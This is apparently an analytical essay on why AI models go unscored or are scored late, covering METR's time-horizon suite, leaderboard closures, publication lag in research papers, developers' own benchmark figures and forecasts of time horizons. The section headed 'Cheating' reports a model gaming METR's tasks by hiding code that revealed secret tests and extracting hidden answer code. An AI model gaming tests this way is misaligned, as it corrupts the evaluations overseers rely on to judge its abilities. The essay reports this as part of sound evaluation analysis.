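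A model without a time horizon may still have had a thorough outside evaluation. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day Artificial Analysis covered the model's launch. METR had API access for 10 business days and tested the model on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Another used a set of rated conceptual arguments.

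The tests examined whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. A time horizon could help answer both questions but couldn't settle either.

Ten business days is also about the minimum METR gives for a time-horizon evaluation, so lack of time with the model is probably not the whole reason Opus 5.5 got no time horizon in September. METR had a different purpose, and by then its suite could no longer measure the strongest models well.

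METR wrote its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. Its broader assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, called the same version of the model "Model 3 Early". Until a later summary linked the two names, readers looking for results on Mythos 5.2 had no obvious way to find them in that assessment.

METR's priorities are sensible for an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk. Judging whether a company's AI research is speeding up seems more valuable than adding every new model to its chart. But the chart is therefore incomplete as a ranking, and a missing model could be weaker than the listed ones, stronger, or just less relevant to METR's work.

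### When a suite is too easy

A suite reaches saturation when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. On an ordinary test, the scores bunch near a maximum. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a long multiple-choice test, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

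Models can reach near-perfect scores on newer tests much faster. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had almost full marks on it by September. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. Evaluators can still run such tests on the next model, but they would learn little from the results.

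The problem with METR's measure is different, in that the range of error becomes very wide when METR can't find enough tasks that the model fails. Scores don't bunch together, because a time horizon has no maximum.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. It also gives METR's estimates for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The 50% estimate falls in the range where the suite has only those five tasks.

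METR's curve puts the chance of completing a task at 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness, as before. At the 80% horizon, t₈₀, that chance is 0.8. That makes (t₈₀/h)^β equal to 1/4, so

β = ln 4 / ln(h/t₈₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For these figures β is about 0.8. Suppose all five of the longest tasks take 20 hours. A model with a horizon of 17.4 hours would complete each with a chance of 47%, or about 2.4 of the five on average. A model with twice that horizon would have a chance of 61% and complete about 3.0. Doubling the horizon changes the expected result by less than one task.

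Repeating the tasks has limited value, because a model often succeeds on a given task every time or fails every time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. METR therefore needs more long tasks rather than more runs of the same five.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could already have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

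#### Cheating

Cheating made the long tasks even less useful. According to Metavert, METR's May Frontier Risk Report found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

METR could not produce a usable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

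METR's estimate for the model was about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It had tested the model and could have posted a number in June, but its policy is to publish only estimates it can stand behind, so the model remained without a published estimate.

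#### The gap from May to November 2026

METR had anticipated the problem and said in January that it was working on more long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January | METR announces a larger suite and says it needs still more long tasks |
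| 5 March | Cotra, by now at METR, calls the suite nearly saturated |
| 8 May | METR adds an early Claude Mythos Preview and marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable |
| 26 June | METR reports that it has no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 13 August | The newest entry in METR's log is still 8 May |
| 6 October | Metavert finds the same |
| 20 November | Kinniment and colleagues publish results on new, harder tasks |

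METR went at least 151 days without adding a model to its log, and 196 days if it published nothing in the six weeks after Metavert looked. Before that, it had never gone more than 72 days.

Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were already unscored when the gap began, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also unscored from June. In October, Metavert found that every newer frontier model was missing too, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

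Other evaluators scored models that were missing from METR's chart. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives ECI scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't replace time horizons, which measure something different, but they show that the models could be tested.

At least some of the missing models appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that names GPT-6 Astra among the models METR measured. That makes Astra's wait about 11 weeks. Newsroom America mentions Opus 5.5's results on new tasks in which models design AI evaluations, but these aren't time horizons.

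If METR also scored GPT-5.5 that day, the score came 211 days after the model's release, when OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2. A score that late is useful for studying how fast models have improved, but it is little help in choosing a model.

#### Why new tasks take so long to make

More long tasks would fix much of this, but timing them is expensive. METR pays the programmers who time its tasks at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing 20 such tasks with three people each would cost at least $480,000 and take 9,600 hours of skilled work. METR might well be able to raise that money, but finding the people would be harder, because each attempt takes four full working weeks and Lee expects many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

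A new suite can also be out of date before it is finished. METR worked with Epoch AI on a set of long tasks called MirrorCode. Models partly saturated it during development, according to a reply from METR's side in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*. The tasks also turned out to be less representative of those in the existing suite.

A new suite needs room for models to improve while it is being built. On METR's figures, time horizons have been doubling about every 129 days. At that rate, they would nearly triple in 196 days (a factor of 2^(196/129)). A team that started in May with tasks just hard enough for a model with a 16-hour time horizon would have needed tasks for a 46-hour model by November. The team has to write tasks for models that don't exist yet, so it can't check whether the tasks are hard enough.

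For the much longer tasks in its November suite, METR estimated how long humans would take. Estimating avoids weeks of paid human attempts, but it makes the times less certain. METR also added open-ended tasks, such as designing an evaluation, which its own researchers score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks. Scoring them also takes people's time for every model, which could bring back the capacity problem.

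### Closed and revised leaderboards

A leaderboard that has closed will never score models released afterward. Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to compare open-weight models on the same tests. It replaced all six tests in June 2024, when models had become too good at the old ones, and retired the leaderboard in March 2025. The old results remain available.

A maintainer can also freeze one board and start another. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, used to rank models on 133 Python exercises, and the leading models were getting close to full marks. In December 2024 its maintainer replaced that board with Aider polyglot, which has 225 harder exercises in six programming languages. Aider polyglot also accepts results from users, so whether a model gets a score can depend on whether a volunteer runs the test.

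A change of rules can also leave some entrants without a score. In November 2025, SWE-bench's maintainers began accepting submissions to two of its boards, Verified and Multilingual, only from academic and research teams with open methods and published papers. A company with a new coding product could no longer submit its result. The underlying model might still get a score, because the maintainers also run models themselves with a simple common scaffold.

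Revision affects models that already have scores. METR gave three kinds of reason for re-estimating only 14 of 33 models on its January 2026 suite:

- Some were no longer publicly available.
- Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed large changes to the scaffold.
- Some had been far behind the best models at release, so a new estimate was unlikely to change the trend.

METR mostly left out weaker models. It labeled 17 of the original 33 models as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 it re-estimated. If the label means the same in both lists, METR kept about two thirds of the leading models and only a fifth of the others. This is a reasonable way to save work when charting the frontier, but it makes the new list much less useful for comparing ordinary models.

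METR's January comparison has no new estimates for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4, although all three were less than seven months old at the time. No log entry up to 8 May adds one. The models kept their old scores, so comparing any of them with GPT-5.4 meant using results from two different suites.

A company can also withdraw a closed model before an evaluator gets to it. METR tested one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks using its old software, because OpenAI was about to withdraw them. If METR had waited for the new software, it would have missed both. For most unscored models, the delay is not yet known and needs to be treated statistically as censored data, but an evaluator without special access can no longer score a closed model once the company withdraws it. Anyone who kept the files of an open-weight model can still run it years later.

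### Making the gaps readable

An empty place on a leaderboard can mean that a model is waiting to be tested, that the evaluator chose to skip it, or that a test gave no usable result. Leaderboards could remove most of this confusion with a few lines of text, and evaluators have already published enough information to write some of them, as these examples show.

| Model and suite | Status | Reason |
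|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time horizon | Tested, no reliable estimate | Result depends on the treatment of cheating |
| Claude Fable 5, ARC Prize's verified tests | Declined to test | Anthropic required data retention |
| GPT-3.5, METR's January 2026 suite | Not re-estimated | Needs a different scaffold |
| GPT-5.5, METR's time horizon (August 2026) | No estimate yet | None given |

METR's short list of missing models was a good start, but METR didn't say why they were missing, and the list was out of date by August. It didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR had published a page about that model in June. A useful list of pending models would show when the evaluator last updated it and whether testing had begun.

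A list of pending tests could reveal a confidential model or put pressure on the evaluator to publish a weak estimate. Listing only public models avoids the first problem. The second is harder to avoid, but the evaluator can at least publish an honest entry such as "tested, no reliable estimate".

A coverage rule would help readers understand why a model isn't on the pending list. For example, an evaluator could promise to test each major developer's most capable public model and nothing else. The rule should use only facts known before testing. If it depended on the results, the evaluator could leave out disappointing scores without breaking the rule, and its chart would make progress look faster than it is.

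The last useful item is a closing date. A leaderboard that has stopped scoring new models can look the same as a slow one, and its top model may stay in first place for years. The maintainer should give the date of the last model it considered, which may be earlier than the last edit to the page. When a new suite replaces an old one, the maintainer should also say which old models it will test again, so people know whether to wait for a new score or use the old one.

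## The longer delay in published research

Academic researchers also test AI models independently, but their results take much longer to appear than leaderboard scores. Artificial Analysis often scores a model on release day, while the newest model tested in a medical paper is typically more than a year old at publication. Faster peer review would remove only part of this delay, because many of the models were already out of date when researchers submitted their papers.

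### Where the time goes

Researchers have to choose a model, design a study, run the tests, analyse the results and write them up. Publishing in a journal then adds time for peer review (in which outside experts check the work), revision and production. They can avoid that wait by posting a preprint, a version they make public before peer review.

Because papers often use their own set of tasks, the newest model's age at publication is in effect the paper's reporting lag. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, splits that age into two parts:

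A = R + D.

A is the model's age in days at publication, R is its age in days when the journal received the manuscript, and D is the number of days from receipt to publication. R includes any time between the model's release and the start of the study, and any time lost to rejections by other journals.

Gabashvili examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026. Some journal articles came out after the developer had released a successor to the newest model they tested. In 80.6% of those with usable dates, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript, so the article would have come out after it even with instant peer review.

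The models in preprints were 109 days younger on average than those in journal manuscripts at receipt (95% confidence interval 66 to 152 days). This comparison excludes the journal's processing time, so the difference must arise before the journal receives the manuscript. Preprint authors may choose newer models or work faster, but the preprints and articles were different papers, so the comparison can't show which.

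For the total delay, Gabashvili cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of 5,343 medical papers. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 14.2 months at publication, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers.

A long lag can mean that researchers tested an old model, or that they tested a new one and published late. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January 2025, and two papers about it come out on 1 July 2026. One team tested the model in its first week but took nearly 18 months to publish the results. The other team tested it in June 2026, when much stronger models were available, and published within weeks. Both papers have a lag of 546 days, so the lag alone doesn't show whether a team needed to publish faster or test a newer model.

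### How far behind the tested models are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how far the models in research papers were behind the best ones available at the time of testing. They searched OpenAlex, an index of research papers, for work on language models dated from January 2022 to 1 April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested named language models on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

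For each paper they calculated a gap on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined capability score:

gap = (ECI of the best model publicly available at the time of the test) − (ECI of the best model in the paper).

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and the middle half of papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

To show what 10 points means, the authors compare two Claude models that are one major version and one product tier apart. Anthropic released them nine months apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. The median gap is about 1.3 times as large.

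The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. If the gap grew by 4 points a year, the scores of models in papers rose by about 8.4 points a year, two thirds as fast as the best available score.

Part of the gap arises because some papers test weaker models rather than older ones. A paper that tested GPT-4o mini when the stronger GPT-4o was available has a gap even if both models were new.

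A large gap can lead readers to take an old result as current. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The gap doesn't make a paper's findings wrong, since a newer model might have failed the same test.

### What the missing test dates do to the result

The gap depends on when researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check, only 877 (18.4%) gave a testing date. For the rest, they assumed that testing was 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

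In the example above, this rule would date both teams' tests to 2 January 2026 and give both papers the same gap, even though one team had tested a brand-new model. The audit therefore can't fully separate delays from testing old models from delays in publication.

The authors also tried other assumptions:

| Assumed days from testing to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
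| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 (main result) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is smaller if testing happened earlier, because the best available model was weaker then. But it stays positive and keeps growing under every assumption, so the typical paper very probably tested a model below the frontier, though how far below is much less certain.

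For the 746 papers that stated a usable test date and had the necessary scores, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main result. At least a quarter of these papers had no gap.

One likely reason is that 180 days is too short for journal articles. That is roughly the median time from submission to publication, so the rule in effect treats the submission date as the test date. Time spent on analysis, writing and earlier rejections would make the real test date earlier. With 365 days instead, the median falls to 3.83, close to the figure for papers with stated dates.

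But those 746 papers may also be unusual. Medical papers gave a date 28% of the time and coding papers 5%, and authors who record the date may choose their models more carefully. The papers with accessible full text were also more likely to come from 2023 and 2024. The median gap was 2.21 points for papers from 2024 and 14.01 for papers from 2025 onward.

Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would test directly whether the rule explains the difference. It would if their median gap rose to around 10 points, but if the gap stayed near 3.5, the difference would come from the papers. Without that check, 10.45 seems more likely to be too high than too low for journal articles.

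The rule probably understates the gap for preprints, because authors can post them soon after testing. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for papers on the preprint site arXiv. If the rule overstates the first figure and understates the second, the true difference is smaller.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. The authors found 2,659 papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version, and treated those mentions as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Leaving those papers out lowers the overall median to 7.49 points. Assuming instead that each one used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT lowers it to 2.21.

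That last assumption is probably too generous. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers of this kind whose full text did name a specific OpenAI model. Their original assumption overstated the gap for 119 of them, but correcting all 189 left the overall median at 10.45.

### The lag in medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured what they call the evaluation lag, the number of quarters between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. The lag therefore includes the time taken to publish. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, and could calculate the lag for 5,775 of them.

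The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to 18. The lag can grow without researchers becoming slower, because it increases by one quarter every quarter if they keep using a model that its developer has stopped updating. The starting figure was also bound to be low, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023.

To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. The mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by switching to newer models is

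1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%.

Researchers were therefore moving to newer models, but at little more than half the rate needed to keep the lag constant.

Randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance, were especially far behind. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model contributes more to this lag than the time it takes to run a trial. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, trials had about the same lag as other studies. However, 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

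This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials tested a model family that was still being updated. More importantly, the method dates each family by its newest release at the time of publication, not by the version tested. If a trial spent two years on an early version of GPT-4, the method uses the release date of the latest GPT-4 and leaves out most of the delay.

The discontinued group has a similar problem. If a team started a trial with GPT-3.5 when it was current and finished after OpenAI had discontinued it, the method would count that as a study of a discontinued model. Slow trials could therefore still explain much of the difference.

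### Late results from developers

AI companies also publish some of their own results long after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It draws on 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties.

Developers published 1,302 (87%) of their own results when they released the model and 191 (13%) later. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release. Information on the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between about six months and a year and a half to appear.

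These results are self-reported, so they don't count toward the reporting lag as defined here. Late self-reporting can still delay independent work, because outsiders often can't measure a model's energy use or the working conditions of its data labellers until the developer discloses the relevant information. The late reports tended to be more thorough than those at release, but by then many people may already have adopted the model. Reuel and colleagues call these observations preliminary because they found so few late results.

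### Proposed remedies

Even a delay that stays the same length becomes more costly if models go out of use sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed the use of 62 models across more than 108,000 research papers that cited them. For each later release year, the time a model's use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter. If that period were 36 months for one year's models, it would be about 16 months for models released three years later, barely longer than the 14-month delay in medical papers. (The study left out models whose use was still rising, which may exaggerate the trend.)

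Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. At a minimum, authors would state the exact model version, whether their claim is about the best models or a lesser tier, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. These details would take about two sentences, and journals could reject papers without them before peer review.

That minimum leaves out the test date, although the full checklist includes it. A companion document instead treats the version and the date as the two essential items, and the authors haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The date should be compulsory, because without it readers can't tell whether the model was already old when tested or the paper was published late. In a study of 159 papers from leading medical journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, 97% gave the model version but only 51% gave the date of use.

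Better reporting would let readers judge how dated a result is, though it wouldn't make research faster. Reporting rules also need enforcement. A guideline for trials of medical AI already requires authors to state the AI's version. But only half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked gave such details in the title or abstract, though some of the others may have given them in the full text.

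Gringras and Salahshoor also suggest that research funders pay for access to stronger models. This would help if cost keeps researchers on older ones, but the audit didn't test why researchers chose their models. It also wouldn't help unfunded research or papers that spend a year in peer review.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials commit to the newest model at registration and adapt as new ones appear. Researchers could also design the trial so that the model can be replaced. However, changing models midway makes it harder to tell which one produced the result. Reporting each model separately would solve that, but the trial would need more participants.

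Gabashvili recommends publishing results earlier and updating them in numbered versions. Posting a preprint as soon as the results are ready is probably the easiest way to shorten the publishing delay, though readers would have to use results that haven't been peer reviewed. Posting early doesn't remove the delay that comes from starting a study with an old model.

Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. The new audit should show whether the gap has narrowed, but it would take a separate study to show whether the checklist was the reason.

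## What readers use before an independent score exists

Until an independent score appears, most readers have only the developer's figures. These seem fairly accurate on at least one standard question set, but companies report results on such different tests that their figures are hard to compare. Forecasters can also estimate a missing score from a model's other results, though one attempt in February 2026 missed METR's figures by 27% to 72%. An early independent score is probably a better guide than either, even if the evaluator later has to correct it.

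### Developers' own scores

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, is convenient for checking developers' figures because so many companies report scores on it. Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with its own.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error of Epoch's score |
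|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error:

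z = (published score − Epoch's score) / standard error.

The z values here ranged from −1 to 1, so none of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

The test could easily miss a small exaggeration. Its standard error is 2.7, so a developer could overstate its score by five points without producing a significant result. Most of that standard error comes from the small number of questions. Developers used the same questions, so much of this uncertainty cancels out, and the test is less likely to detect exaggeration than it appears.

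Six of the seven developers that published a score gave a higher one than Epoch did. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. (Mistral published none, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.)

SPAR Research's *How We Built This* describes a broader comparison, which paired developers' scores with outside scores for the same model and benchmark. Only 15 benchmarks had enough pairs to study, because most had results from only one kind of source. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, cites this research as finding that developers' scores were 1.13 points higher on average, based on 180 pairs. But SPAR Research has also published an average of 5.0 points. Until someone reconciles the two figures, the evidence that developers' scores run high is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap.

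Agreement on a question set is also weak evidence of agreement on agent tests, where the scaffold affects scores much more. ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds and published both results on launch day, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

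Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. The fair comparison was 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had left out the difference in scaffolds.

A developer's figures can also change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the same launch announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score OpenAI gave for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

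OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and to normal variation of a few points between runs. Some of the changes were larger than a few points, though not all of them favoured Astra. A comparison using figures copied on the first afternoon could have differed from one using figures copied the next day.

### Different companies, different tests

Even accurate scores are of limited use if companies report different benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing models in 2025, and found 231 across 139 releases. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

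That leaves about 85 benchmarks that at least two developers used, few of which were widely used. GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench (a coding test) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) were among the exceptions. The announcements for 27 of the 139 releases highlighted no benchmarks. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, so some missing scores may have been in technical documents.

Each developer chooses which tests to report, so two new models often have only one or two in common. That choice also makes the other scores hard to interpret. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival overall, but the difference between them varies randomly from test to test with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs 20 tests and highlights the five where its model compares best, the model will appear about 3.6 points ahead on average, even if every score is correct.

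The rivals' scores in a developer's table may not be comparable either. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models. In 22, the developers copied at least some rivals' scores from other reports, where the testing conditions may have differed. Developers reran the rival models under the same conditions as their own in only eight of the 40 reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

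Developers' scores are thus most useful for estimating roughly how a model performs on a well-known question set. They are a weak basis for ranking new models, especially on agent tasks.

### Predicting a time horizon

A forecaster can try to get around the missing overlap with a statistical model like the one behind the ECI, Epoch's combined capability score. In February 2026, one forecaster on a public forum used this approach to predict METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February.

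The first step was to put models on a common scale. In a standard version of the method, a model's expected score s on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The fit estimates all three from the available scores.

The forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch's data, including SWE-Bench Pro and ARC-AGI-2, because some recent models had scores on few others. The fit used ten benchmarks in all, chosen because they were agentic or difficult.

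The second step related capability to METR's results:

ln H = k + mC,

where H is the time horizon and k and m are constants. The forecaster fitted this line to eight models that METR had already measured, giving the strongest up to about twice the weight of the weakest. The line passed very close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but both were apparently among the eight models used to draw it, so this was not a real test.

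The forecaster found only three published scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and four for Opus 4.6. Both had scores on just one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Opus still had a much higher predicted time horizon because it had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark according to the fit.

The forecaster distrusted that result because they suspected that both companies had published the scores that suited them. Their final guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for Codex. The forecaster's Twitter followers had expected 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for Codex in an informal poll.

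#### How one new model changed the ranking

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February with a long list of scores, and the forecaster reran the calculation the next day. Codex now came out slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of both at 11 hours.

Neither Opus nor Codex had changed. But Gemini's results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. Rearranging the formula for s shows why this matters:

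C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a.

If the estimated difficulty of a benchmark falls by 3 points, the capability implied by a given score on it also falls by 3 points. Opus's estimate had relied heavily on its ARC-AGI-2 score, and Codex had a score on SWE-Bench Pro. Each model had only three or four scores, so a change in one benchmark's estimated difficulty was enough to reverse their order.

#### Checking the prediction

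METR published time horizons for Opus 4.6 and Codex on 20 February. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded them as 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for Codex. METR corrected these in March to 12.0 and 5.8 hours, according to the data that Donahue used. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in April, and Metavert gives the model's time horizon as about 6.4 hours.

| Model | Prediction | METR's first figure | Error | METR's corrected figure | Error |
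|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 hours | 14.5 hours | −40% | 12.0 hours | −27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 hours | 6.5 hours | +27% | 5.8 hours | +42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 hours | Published after the correction | – | 6.4 hours | +72% |

The errors are (prediction − METR's figure) / METR's figure. The predictions for Opus and Codex are the forecaster's adjusted guesses, while Gemini's is the unadjusted result of the calculation. The forecaster expected Gemini to fall short of that result because Gemini 3 Pro had scored 18.5% below its fitted value. Reducing the prediction by the same percentage would have given 9.0 hours and an error of 40%.

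The guesses ranked Opus and Codex correctly but put them almost level, whereas METR's figure for Opus was about twice its figure for Codex. The revised calculation was less accurate because it ranked Opus last of the three models, while METR ranked it first. It was reasonable to suspect selective reporting, but the forecaster lowered the estimate for Opus too much.

All three predictions fall within METR's 95% ranges, but those ranges are very wide (5.3 to 66 hours for Opus). A simpler guess, that each new model would match GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours, would have missed Opus by 45%, Codex by 13% and Gemini by 3%. That guess would have been closer than the forecast for two of the three models. Its one large miss was Opus, the kind of sudden jump that people following AI progress most want to know about.

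The errors were also large compared with the wait. If time horizons double every 129 days, a 1.4-fold error equals about two months of progress, whereas METR took only 15 days to score Opus and Codex.

#### Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

Two later forecasts fitted past data much more closely but predicted different time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview. Donahue predicted about 16 hours, using developers' scores and 14 earlier models. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting predicted 40.3 hours, using a version of the index that Anthropic calculates partly from its own private benchmarks.

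Both had an R² above 0.97, meaning capability accounted for more than 97% of the variation in past time horizons on a log scale. Despite the close fit to past models, predictions for later ones remained uncertain. Donahue also fitted other curves to a slightly larger set of models, and those curves gave predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours.

METR's estimate of about 17.4 hours, which seems to favour Donahue, was unreliable and was for the early version of Mythos Preview. Both forecasts used scores from the stronger April version.

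The 80% time horizon was still measurable, but it has the same version mismatch. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) compares an earlier prediction of 5.5 hours with METR's result of 3 hours 6 minutes and notes that the mismatch could explain the gap, so neither forecast has had a proper test.

The second forecast also changed when Anthropic recalculated its index, apparently from 11 evaluations instead of 25. The prediction for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours. As with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, the choice of benchmarks changed the result.

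Readers also can't substitute a time horizon from another suite for METR's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning tasks and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. The ratio is about five for GPT-5.2 and about six for Gemini 3 Pro, so no fixed multiplier converts WeirdML's hours into METR's. The two suites do rank these three models in the same order, so WeirdML could help with an early ranking.

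### Independent scores that change later

METR corrected its first figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex after 11 days. The correction, on 3 March 2026, lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, including 17% for Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The mistake was a penalty on steep curves. METR's software was choosing the time horizon h and the steepness β to make

10 × (fit to the data) − β²

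as large as possible, when it should have considered only the fit. Statisticians often add such a penalty to stop a model from following random noise too closely. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. METR fixed the problem by raising the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A shallower curve has a large effect on the strongest models, because their 50% point depends on extending the curve beyond most of the data. From the formula for METR's curve, the 50% horizon is

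h = t₈₀ × 4^(1/β),

where t₈₀ is the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With β at 0.595, h is 12.0 hours. With β at 0.55, only 8% lower, h is 14.5 hours. (This is a simplification, because the penalty also moved the 80% horizon.)

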